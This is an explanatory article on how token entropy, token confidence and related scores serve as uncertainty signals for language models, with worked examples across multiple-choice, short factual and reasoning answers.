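# Output entropy and token confidence as uncertainty signals in multiple-choice, factual, reasoning and free-form tasks

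## What token entropy and token confidence measure

A large language model writes by giving a probability to every token that could come next, choosing one, and repeating. A token is often a word or part of a word. At some steps nearly all the probability is on a single token, and at others it is spread over dozens. Researchers use that spread to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Token entropy measures the spread over the whole vocabulary, and token confidence is the largest probability given to any one token. Both belong to uncertainty quantification, a field that tries to score how far a user should trust each output. The two measures are easy to compute but harder to interpret, because the same value can mean different things when the answer is an option letter, a date, the end of a long calculation or a page of advice.

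### From logits to text

In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token starts as a vector of numbers, a stack of layers updates that vector, and a final matrix converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, sort uncertainty methods by the stage of this computation that they read. Entropy and confidence read the last stage, where the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$,

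$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and, to keep the arithmetic small, only four tokens have any chance of coming next. Their logits are 2.64 for "Canberra", 1.39 for "Sydney", 0 for "Melbourne" and 0 for "The". The exponentials are about 14, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities as they are, because only differences between logits matter. (Dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, does change them.)

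A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again, so every distribution depends on the text before it, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Because of this dependence, a mistake can show up as a low probability only at the token where it occurs. If the model samples "Sydney", it computes the rest of the sentence given that word, and the following tokens may all be highly probable even though "Sydney" is wrong.

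### Scores for a token and for an answer

Token entropy at position $t$ is the Shannon entropy of the distribution there:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The Australian example has an entropy of 0.87 nats, about the same as a choice among 2.4 equally likely tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. This maximum is 1.39 nats for four tokens and 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000.

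Token confidence, also called maximum softmax probability, is $c_t=\max_v p_t(v)$, which is 0.70 here. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, $m_t=p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}$, which is 0.50 here.

Entropy, confidence and margin usually rank positions similarly by uncertainty, but they can differ. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at one position, while at another, one token has 0.70 and thirty others have 0.01 each. Confidence is 0.70 at both. The second position is more uncertain by entropy, which is 1.63 nats there and 0.61 at the first. The first is more uncertain by margin, because the gap between its top two tokens is only 0.40, compared with 0.69 at the second.

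For a whole answer the basic quantity is the sequence log-probability, the logarithm of the product above:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The one-token answer "Canberra" has a log-probability of $\ln 0.70=-0.36$. If sampling instead produces "The capital is Canberra", with token probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, the product is 0.034 and the log-probability is −3.38. Both answers are correct and mean the same thing, but the shorter one is twenty times as probable. The log-probability sum uses the probability of each sampled token, which is 0.05 for "The", while token confidence at that position is still 0.70. The two values are equal only under greedy decoding.

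The raw sum of token log-probabilities tends to be lower for longer answers, even when the model is equally confident in each token. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while fifty have 0.005. Length normalisation, the usual remedy, divides the sum by the number of tokens $T$. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that perplexity, a familiar measure in language modelling, is the exponential of the negated average, $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(y\mid x)\right)$.

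### Reducing many token scores to one

Each token in an answer has its own entropy, but a user deciding whether to trust the answer wants a single number. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) compares six ways to reduce the per-token values to one score. The table shows these six scores, along with one that uses only the first token, for "It opened in 1932", an invented reply to a question about when a bridge opened. The four tokens have confidences of 0.55, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.60. At each position, one alternative token has all the remaining probability, and decoding is greedy.

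| Score | Formula | Value | Where it assumes the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | 0.45 | Across much of the answer |
| Maximum entropy | $\max_t H_t$ | 0.69 | At one badly spread position |
| Early entropy | mean of $H_t$ over the first 20 tokens | 0.45 | Near the start |
| First-token entropy | $H_1$ | 0.69 | In the opening token, which settles the rest |
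| Minimum confidence | $\min_t c_t$ | 0.55 | At the one weakest choice |
| Mean margin | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t m_t$ | 0.52 | Wherever a close rival stands |
| Length-normalised log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | −0.31 | In every token equally |

Only the year token can make this reply false. But the token with the highest entropy and the lowest confidence is "It", because the model could just as well have opened with "The bridge". A monitor that used either maximum entropy or minimum confidence would therefore flag a harmless choice between two openings.

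Averages have a different weakness, which is that many confident tokens can hide a doubtful one. If a name has probability 0.2 and every other token in the answer has probability 0.99, the length-normalised log-probability is −0.41 for an answer of four tokens and −0.05 for an answer of forty, even though the name is equally doubtful in both.

Several methods try to give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. According to Kang and colleagues, MARS raises each token's probability to a power that depends on how much the token contributes to answering the question, and TokenSAR weights tokens by how much they matter to the meaning. Other methods split the text into separate claims and combine the token probabilities within each one. Liang and colleagues explain that a whole sequence is often too coarse a unit of meaning and a single token too fine. The token distribution does not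 show which tokens matter, so all of these methods need a separate judgement about that.

They also need the probabilities, which a commercial provider may withhold. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a page in its API reference, lists an option that returns log-probabilities with the output text. As of November 2026, however, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

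### What spreads the distribution

The softmax distribution gives the probability of each possible next token, and nothing in it connects those probabilities to whether the answer is true. The word "confidence" is misleading because it blurs this difference. Liang and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the dispersion of the model's predictions, which has no correct value to compare it with, and "confidence" to mean a belief that the answer is correct, which can be checked against the facts. In those terms, "token confidence" is a misnomer, since it measures dispersion, which people hope will track correctness.

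High token entropy often does accompany wrong answers, because missing knowledge is one cause of a spread-out distribution. If the training text didn't firmly link an obscure chemist to a birth year, the model will give several years similar probabilities, and whichever one it outputs is likely to be the kind of error a detector is meant to catch.

The other causes of high entropy have little to do with error. The most common is wording. "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability at the first token even though they give the same answer. In longer answers, the order of the material also adds entropy. A reply about a persistent cough can open with likely causes or with the signs that call for a doctor, and the first few tokens determine which. The question itself can also raise entropy. "Who won the World Cup?" does not name a sport or a year, so even a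 model that knew every tournament perfectly would have to spread its probability across several answers. "Name a river in France" is clear but has dozens of right answers, so a good model should produce high entropy.

The theory of uncertainty has a name for part of this division. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it; aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data or the question, and more data cannot. In the Bayesian treatment, which regards the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain too, total entropy splits into two terms:

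$$H[y\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]+I[y;\theta\mid x]$$

The entropy of the models' average prediction is the sum of two terms. The first is the average entropy of the individual models and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the output and the parameters, which grows as plausible models disagree, and represents epistemic uncertainty. For example, if two models both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, their average prediction has 0.69 nats of entropy, all from the first term. If one model instead gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from the second term. A single model with fixed weights makes only one prediction, so its token entropy alone isn't enough to separate the two terms. Researchers approximate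 the split with small ensembles or random changes to the weights, because large models have too many parameters for an exact calculation.

Standard tests compare uncertainty scores with correctness, so in effect a method scores well by measuring the epistemic part of uncertainty, as Kang and colleagues observe. For that purpose, entropy that comes from wording, order, ambiguity or several right answers is noise.

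Low entropy can also mislead, because a model may put nearly all its probability on a misconception that is common in its training text. Liang and colleagues illustrate both failures with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed with one another but were wrong. On an opinion question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings even though the sampled answers all took the same side.

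### Ranking, calibration and selective answering

How well a score works is therefore an empirical question with two parts. The first is ranking, or whether wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

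Values under 0.5 also occur. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and tested whether entropy and similar scores could separate the corrupted chains from clean ones. Maximum entropy scored exactly 0.500 on the models without extended reasoning that they report. On Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on, it scored 0.308, because the corrupted chains had lower entropy than the clean ones. The task was to detect a planted error in the context, which is easier to define than a wrong final answer, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

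Calibration is the agreement between a stated probability and how often the answers turn out right. Answers with a probability of 0.7 should be right 70% of the time. A score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a model gives 0.70 to every answer and is right on 70% of them, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, and half are wrong, its ranking is perfect but its calibration is poor. Entropy is not a probability, so it can be calibrated only after someone fits a map from nats to error rates on labelled examples. Kang and colleagues call that fitting step "calibration", so the word can mean different things in different papers.

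Selective answering depends on ranking. A system replies when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. With the five scores above, accuracy is 60% if the system answers everything. Dropping the most uncertain answer raises it to 75%. Dropping the next one lowers it to 67%, because that answer was right, and dropping a third brings it to 100% with two of the five questions answered. The prediction–rejection ratio summarises how accuracy changes as answers are dropped, on a scale where 0 matches random rejection and 1 matches a perfect ordering. This ratio and AUROC can rank methods differently. Kang and colleagues tested an older model, Llama 3 8B, on the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Eccentricity, a score that measures how far sampled answers scatter in meaning, had a slightly better AUROC than the entropy-based method SAR (0.809 against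 0.804) but a worse rejection ratio (0.645 against 0.679).

Both measures depend on how answers are labeled correct or incorrect. Some papers require an exact match with the reference string, while others accept any answer with the same meaning. Liang and colleagues complain that researchers compare the resulting figures as if the labels were the same.

### P(True), hallucination and confabulation

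One way round the problem of wording is to move the doubt onto a token chosen in advance. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes two steps. The model answers a question. A second prompt then presents the question together with that answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and the score is the probability of "True" as the next token. A long answer and a short one now get their scores at the same place, and it no longer matters how many ways there were to phrase the first reply. (Semantic entropy attacks the same problem by grouping several sampled answers by meaning.)

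P(True) is a next-token probability, so errors in what the model has learned also affect it. Kang and colleagues measured its AUROC on two models that are now old. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.727 on trivia, 0.654 on school mathematics problems and 0.670 on biographies. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.772, 0.833 and 0.658. GPT-4o-mini's stronger result on mathematics did not carry over to biographies, so a good P(True) score on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

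Much of this literature is framed as hallucination detection. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by its source. Kang and colleagues include contradictions of known facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions or the supplied documents, and reasoning that contradicts itself. But many experiments test only whether an answer is incorrect.

A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so it changes when the model runs again. For example, a model is confabulating if it gives a chemist's year of birth as 1871, then 1868, then 1874. If it gives 1871 every time and the right year is 1869, the error is stable, and a score that measures the spread of answers can't detect it.

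### Four formats of answer

The form of the answer affects how much of the spread in token probabilities comes from missing knowledge, and where in the text that spread appears. In a multiple-choice question, the model outputs one letter, so the wording can hardly vary and there is only one distribution to measure. A short factual answer, such as a name, date or phrase, is a few tokens long, and the model can word the same fact in several ways.

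Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly, first from the meanings of sampled answers alone and then with token probabilities and internal activations added. The additions raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.910 on TriviaQA, which has open short answers, but only from 0.796 to 0.807 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When the answer is a letter, its token and its meaning are nearly the same, so the other measurements add little.

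In a reasoning task, the model writes intermediate steps, sometimes totalling thousands of tokens, before the answer span, which is the few tokens that state the result. The final number may have a probability close to 1 simply because the previous line already contains the sum, so any uncertainty would be in earlier tokens. Free-form text has no answer span. A biography or a piece of medical advice contains many claims, some true and some false, and an acceptable reply could have included different claims in a different order.

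## Multiple-choice questions: when one token is the answer

When a prompt labels the possible answers with letters, a single next-token distribution contains a probability for each answer. Token confidence is closer to the probability that an answer is right in this format than in any other.

### From letters to a score

A researcher writes the question and its lettered options into the prompt and tells the model to reply with a letter only. Some of the probability still falls on tokens such as "The" or "Sure", which are not options. The researcher keeps the probabilities of the $K$ option letters and divides each by their sum:

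$$q_i=\frac{p(\ell_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(\ell_j\mid x)}$$

The letter with the largest $q_i$ counts as the model's answer, and that value is the letter confidence. The option entropy is $-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$. Suppose A, B, C and D have raw probabilities of 0.48, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives $q_i$ values of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Letter confidence is then 0.60, the margin over the runner-up is 0.35, and option entropy is 1.03 nats.

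Dividing each option letter's probability by the sum for all the option letters cancels the softmax denominator they share, so the result equals a softmax over the option letters alone. Song and Park (2026) compute it that way in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, using the logits of A to D. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) applies the same method to 13 models. For models that reason first, it allows up to 512 tokens, requires them to end with "Answer: X", and reads the letter probabilities at the position after "Answer:".

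Some commercial interfaces return only part of the token distribution. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, GPT-4o's interface gave the 20 most likely tokens, which in practice included the option letters. Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 offered no comparable list. If a list of top tokens omits an option letter, renormalising over the remaining letters overstates their probabilities.

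Wording mostly stops mattering in this format. If Canberra is option B, every way of naming it becomes the token "B". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) regarded this as crucial in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They argued that without visible options, paraphrases and more specific versions of the same answer would compete with one another, and nobody should expect calibrated probabilities.

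The remaining scores resemble the output of an ordinary classifier, such as a network that sorts photographs by species, which has a fixed list of labels and one score for each. Unlike a classifier's labels, though, the letter B stands for something different in every question. The model has to connect the letter to the text beside it, and any bias towards the letter itself also affects the score.

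### Entropy and the number of options

Option entropy depends on how many options there are. If the top option has probability 0.5 and the others share the rest evenly, the entropy is

$$H=\ln 2+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(K-1)$$

which is 0.69 nats for two options and 1.79 for ten. A threshold of 1 nat would accept the first answer and reject the second, although letter confidence is the same. The usual remedy is to divide by $\ln K$, the largest possible value, so that the score runs from 0 to 1 for any number of options. The table applies it to that case and to a second one, in which two options have 0.5 each and the others have nothing.

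| Options | Top option 0.5, rest even: entropy | Divided by $\ln K$ | Two options at 0.5, rest zero: entropy | Divided by $\ln K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, the model is wrong half the time in every row, in both cases, yet normalised entropy ranges from 1.00 down to 0.30. Dividing by $\ln K$ corrects for the number of options but not for how many of them are plausible. Adding eight absurd options to an even choice between two lowers the normalised entropy from 1.00 to 0.30, although the question is just as hard for the model.

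Normalising entropy by its maximum doesn't change the ranking of answers, or therefore AUROC, within an exam where every question has the same number of options. It matters when pooling exams with different numbers of options or carrying a threshold from one to another. Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, converted a threshold of 1.3 nats for ten options, which is 0.565 of the maximum entropy, to 0.78 nats for four options.

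Song and Park record letter confidence separately from the normalised entropy among the options the model did *not* choose. In the example with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the rejected options rescale to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and their normalised entropy is 0.82. This entropy hardly correlated across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering the same questions, so Song and Park use it only as an average over a whole benchmark. How a model divides the remaining probability seems to depend more on the model than on the question.

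### Does letter confidence track correctness?

In the best-known positive result, from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and on MMLU and three other exams. They sorted the probabilities of all options, right and wrong, into ten groups of equal size and compared the mean probability in each group with the share of its options that were correct. For the largest models the two were close, even on TruthfulQA, an exam built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

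Calibration was good partly because the options had letters. It was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the chosen one in full. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on it.

Post-training often damages this calibration, but confidence can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, studied 14 chat models, all miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. In the models that did well on these questions, wrong answers still had lower confidence than right ones. The more accurate a model was, the better its confidence predicted which answers were right, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration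 error. Plaut and colleagues improved results by letting models abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which they chose using a small set of labelled questions.

Sun tested a newer and much larger model, DeepSeek-v3.2, from late 2025. It answered 60.7% of 12,032 questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Right answers had a mean option entropy of 0.84 nats and a mean letter confidence of 0.55, compared with 1.57 nats and 0.25 for wrong answers. Sun re-asked a question if entropy was too high or confidence too low. Answers accepted without re-asking were right 89% of the time, while the first answers to re-asked questions were right 43% of the time.

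That is a wide gap, but other figures in the paper suggest that these scores were not ordinary softmax probabilities. For right answers, mean entropy equals the mean negative log-probability of the correct letter to six decimal places. The mean Brier score, which is the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, equals exactly one minus the mean letter confidence. Both equalities hold if a few letters share the probability equally on every question and the others get none. A real softmax over ten letters would almost never produce such exact ties. With equal shares, entropy could only be 0, $\ln 2$, $\ln 3$ and so on, which would explain why 16 pairs of thresholds flagged only three different shares of the questions (52.8%, 61.1% and 76.3%).

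The accuracies are also odd. DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 14% to 75% on history and from 16% to 66% on law after re-asking. Its first scores were not far above the 10% expected from guessing, but a fault in extracting the answer letters from the first replies would explain this pattern better than a lack of knowledge would. The gap between 0.84 and 1.57 nats is therefore weak evidence about option entropy itself, and it comes from a single preprint.

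Even taken at face value, the signal was much better at identifying wrong answers for one model than for the other. With the same thresholds, DeepSeek's reasoning version was right on 32% of the questions flagged as uncertain, and Qwen3 235B on 78%. Both were right on about 88% of the unflagged questions.

### Confidence relative to a menu

A model's confidence in a letter depends on which other options are listed. The values of $q_i$ add up to 1 whether or not any option is correct, and they measure each option only relative to the others. Suppose a question asks who first described an obscure mineral, and the options are three famous physicists and one mineralogist. A model that could never have supplied the name might still give the mineralogist 0.95 by elimination. Song and Park use this effect deliberately. They replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should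 make the right one obvious, and then look for questions that models still get wrong. They also cite earlier work in which models sometimes chose correctly after researchers had deleted the question. A confidence of 0.95 is therefore not evidence that the model would have produced the answer unaided. Researchers test that by asking the same questions without the options.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could judge each option on its own merits, rather than only rank the options, by replacing the last one with "none of the above". The model must then sometimes reject all the concrete options. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration on the replaced option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, including when the prompt contained twenty solved examples.

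Later models had the same weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, and reported losses of 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the result and then notice that it is missing. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed near their usual level.

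Tam and colleagues examined GPT-4o-mini's letter probabilities and found that its confidence in the option it chose fell by only 0.03 on average when the correct answer was removed, which is troubling for anyone who wants to use confidence as a warning. They also trained Llama 3 8B on such questions with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "none of the above" was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong, so part of the gain probably came simply from choosing that option more often.

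Renormalising also discards the total probability the model gave to the letters. Letters that together hold 0.80 of the probability can give the same values of $q_i$ as letters that hold 0.02. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how the choice between raw and renormalised probabilities affects calibration across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five datasets and five prompt styles. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Switching from raw to renormalised probabilities changed this error by 0.149 on average. In the extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct labelled film reviews as positive or negative under a prompt that altered the reply format, and its error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones.

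Both versions are valid. The raw value is the probability that the model will output that letter next, and it can be tiny when the model is likely to begin with a word such as "Let" or "First" instead. The renormalised value is the probability of that letter if the model had to output one of the answer letters now. Two papers can therefore report very different calibration for the same model on the same exam, so Karmakar and Chatterjee ask authors to state which version they used. The total probability on the letters is also worth reporting, because when it is close to zero, the renormalised score describes a reply that the model would hardly ever give.

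### Letter and position preferences

A model may favor option A regardless of its content. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same position and retested the models. The accuracy of Llama-30B, an early open model, rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the answer was always at A and fell to 41.2% when it was always at D. The version of GPT-3.5 they tested scored highest with the answer at C (74.2%) and lowest with it at D (60.9%).

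The second option is normally also the one marked B, so a model's bias could come from the position or the letter. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by measuring how much GPT-3.5's success at finding the right answer varied across the four letters. In the ordinary format, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C, breaks the link between letter and position. This reduced the deviation only to 5.1, whereas removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. Most of GPT-3.5's bias was therefore a preference for certain letter tokens. Some other models kept a clear preference for certain positions, though the preferred positions varied from task to task.

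The order of the options can change both the model's answer and its confidence. Suppose a model gives answers X and Y probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 based on their content, and gives the letters A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 regardless of content. If these probabilities multiply, then with X at A the products are 0.42 for X and 0.12 for Y, and the model chooses X with a normalized confidence of 0.78. With Y at A, the products are 0.28 for Y and 0.18 for X, and the model chooses Y with a confidence of 0.61.

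One correction is to run the question several times with the contents rotated through the letters and average the probabilities for each content. In the example this gives X 0.58, close to the true 0.6, at a cost of one run for each option. Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe, assumes the multiplication used above:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}\mid x)\propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter})\times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{content})$$

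It estimates the letter prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides the prior out of all the others. Dividing 0.78 by 0.7 and 0.22 by 0.3, then renormalising, recovers 0.6 for X. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it assumes that the model's preference for a letter doesn't depend on the content. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and earlier, so the sizes of the shifts are weak evidence about current models. Swapping the option order on a sample of questions is an easy way to measure the shift in a current model.

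### When the model writes a different answer

Letter probabilities at the first position describe the answer a user sees only if the model goes on to give that answer. Chat models often don't, because they open with "Sure" or refuse. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the top-scoring letter at the first position with the option chosen in the finished reply, for six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, when the models were told to give only a single letter, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The written answers were more accurate, with Llama 2 7B scoring 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first token.

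On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch between first-token choices and written answers reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, and refusals caused only part of it. Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch. But when the prompt included a sample question with the reply "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first token copied the example, and first-token scoring chose C about 85% of the time, while the model's written replies were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found written answers more robust to prompt changes than first-token choices, and about equally robust in the one model whose two answers agreed.

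Prompts that ask for reasoning make the problem far worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored replies to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by their first character. Average accuracy was 79.6% with ordinary prompts but 14.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning first, because the replies began with words like "Looking". Accuracy returned to 80.8% when they added "Final answer:" to the same replies and allowed the models to produce only a letter, so the drop did not reflect a loss of ability. Entropy at the first position would have measured uncertainty about how to begin a sentence. Reading the letter after "Answer:" avoids this, although the reasoning may already have determined which letter comes next.

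### Scoring the words of each option

Some evaluations ignore the option letters and compute the probability of each option's full text after the question, often normalised for length, then choose the highest. This removes any preference for letters such as A or C, but the scores again depend on how the options are worded.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle", and the right answer is "whirlpool bath". A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Different strings for one concept share a fixed amount of probability, but only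 the string listed as an option counts towards the score.

Their correction divides out how common the phrase is anyway:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely the option becomes when the question is added. Suppose "puddle" has probability 0.004 after the question and 0.0004 after the neutral prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.00001. "Puddle" has the higher raw probability, but "whirlpool bath" has the higher ratio, 200 compared with 10.

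On the largest GPT-3 model, the ratio raised accuracy over raw probability from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a science exam, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, the ratio lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length normalisation reached 77.2%. The ratio is also limited as an uncertainty signal because it can exceed 1, so it ranks the options without giving a probability for any of them.

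Higher accuracy didn't prove that competition between synonyms had been the problem. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to measure the competition directly. Nobody can list every synonym of every option, but the synonyms can't hold more probability than the listed options leave over. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. Competition can't change the prediction whenever

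$$1-\sum_i p(y_i\mid x)<p(y_{\text{first}}\mid x)-p(y_{\text{second}}\mid x)$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues then shrank the remainder in six models, on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by showing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples. For instruction-tuned models with two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of the three benchmarks.

Putting more probability on the listed answers did not always make a model more accurate. When the prompt showed the options, the base models OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie put far more probability on the listed answers but answered fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore put nearly all its probability on the listed answers because it has learned the format, and still be unable to tell which one is right. PMI scoring helped when the prompt left out the options, but it generally hurt the models that benefited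 from seeing them. It also lowers the score of an option that would answer many different questions, because that option has a high probability to begin with.

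## Short factual answers: how wording raises entropy

Without lettered options, a model answers a factual question by writing a name, a date or a short sentence. Several wordings of the same answer then share the probability that would go to a single letter in a multiple-choice question. String entropy is the entropy over whole answers, with each wording counted as a different answer. It can be high even when the model puts nearly all its probability on replies that name the right city.

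### Doubt about the fact and choice of wording

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.4), "It's Paris" (0.3), "The capital is Paris" (0.2) or "Lyon" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 1.28 nats, close to the 1.39 nats of four equally likely answers, although 90% of the probability is on Paris. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of answers to distinguish uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about phrasing.

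These two parts add up exactly. Let $S$ be the string that the model writes and $M$ its meaning. The chain rule of entropy expands their joint entropy in either order:

$$H(S)+H(M\mid S)=H(M)+H(S\mid M)$$

In the context of the question, each string has one meaning, so knowing the string leaves no doubt about the meaning. That makes $H(M\mid S)$ zero:

$$H(S)=H(M)+H(S\mid M)$$

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it, which gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1. The entropy over meanings, $H(M)$, is therefore 0.33 nats. If the answer is Paris, its three wordings have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, with an entropy of 1.06 nats. Lyon has only one wording, so it adds nothing to $H(S\mid M)$, which is 1.06 weighted by the 0.9 probability of Paris, or 0.95 nats. About three quarters of the string entropy therefore comes from wording.

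A model that doesn't know the answer can produce the same four probabilities. The table compares the French example with invented answers to a question about the capital of Kazakhstan, which is Astana.

| Answers and probabilities | String entropy | From meaning | From wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital is Paris" 0.2, "Lyon" 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| "Astana" 0.4, "Almaty" 0.3, "Tashkent" 0.2, "It's Astana" 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.25 |

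Neither term can be negative, so string entropy is an upper limit on the entropy over meanings. A string entropy of 0.1 nats therefore means there is little uncertainty about the fact, though the answer can still be wrong. A high string entropy can occur whether or not the fact is uncertain. For example, twenty equally likely wordings of a single answer have a string entropy of 3.0 nats, with no uncertainty about the fact.

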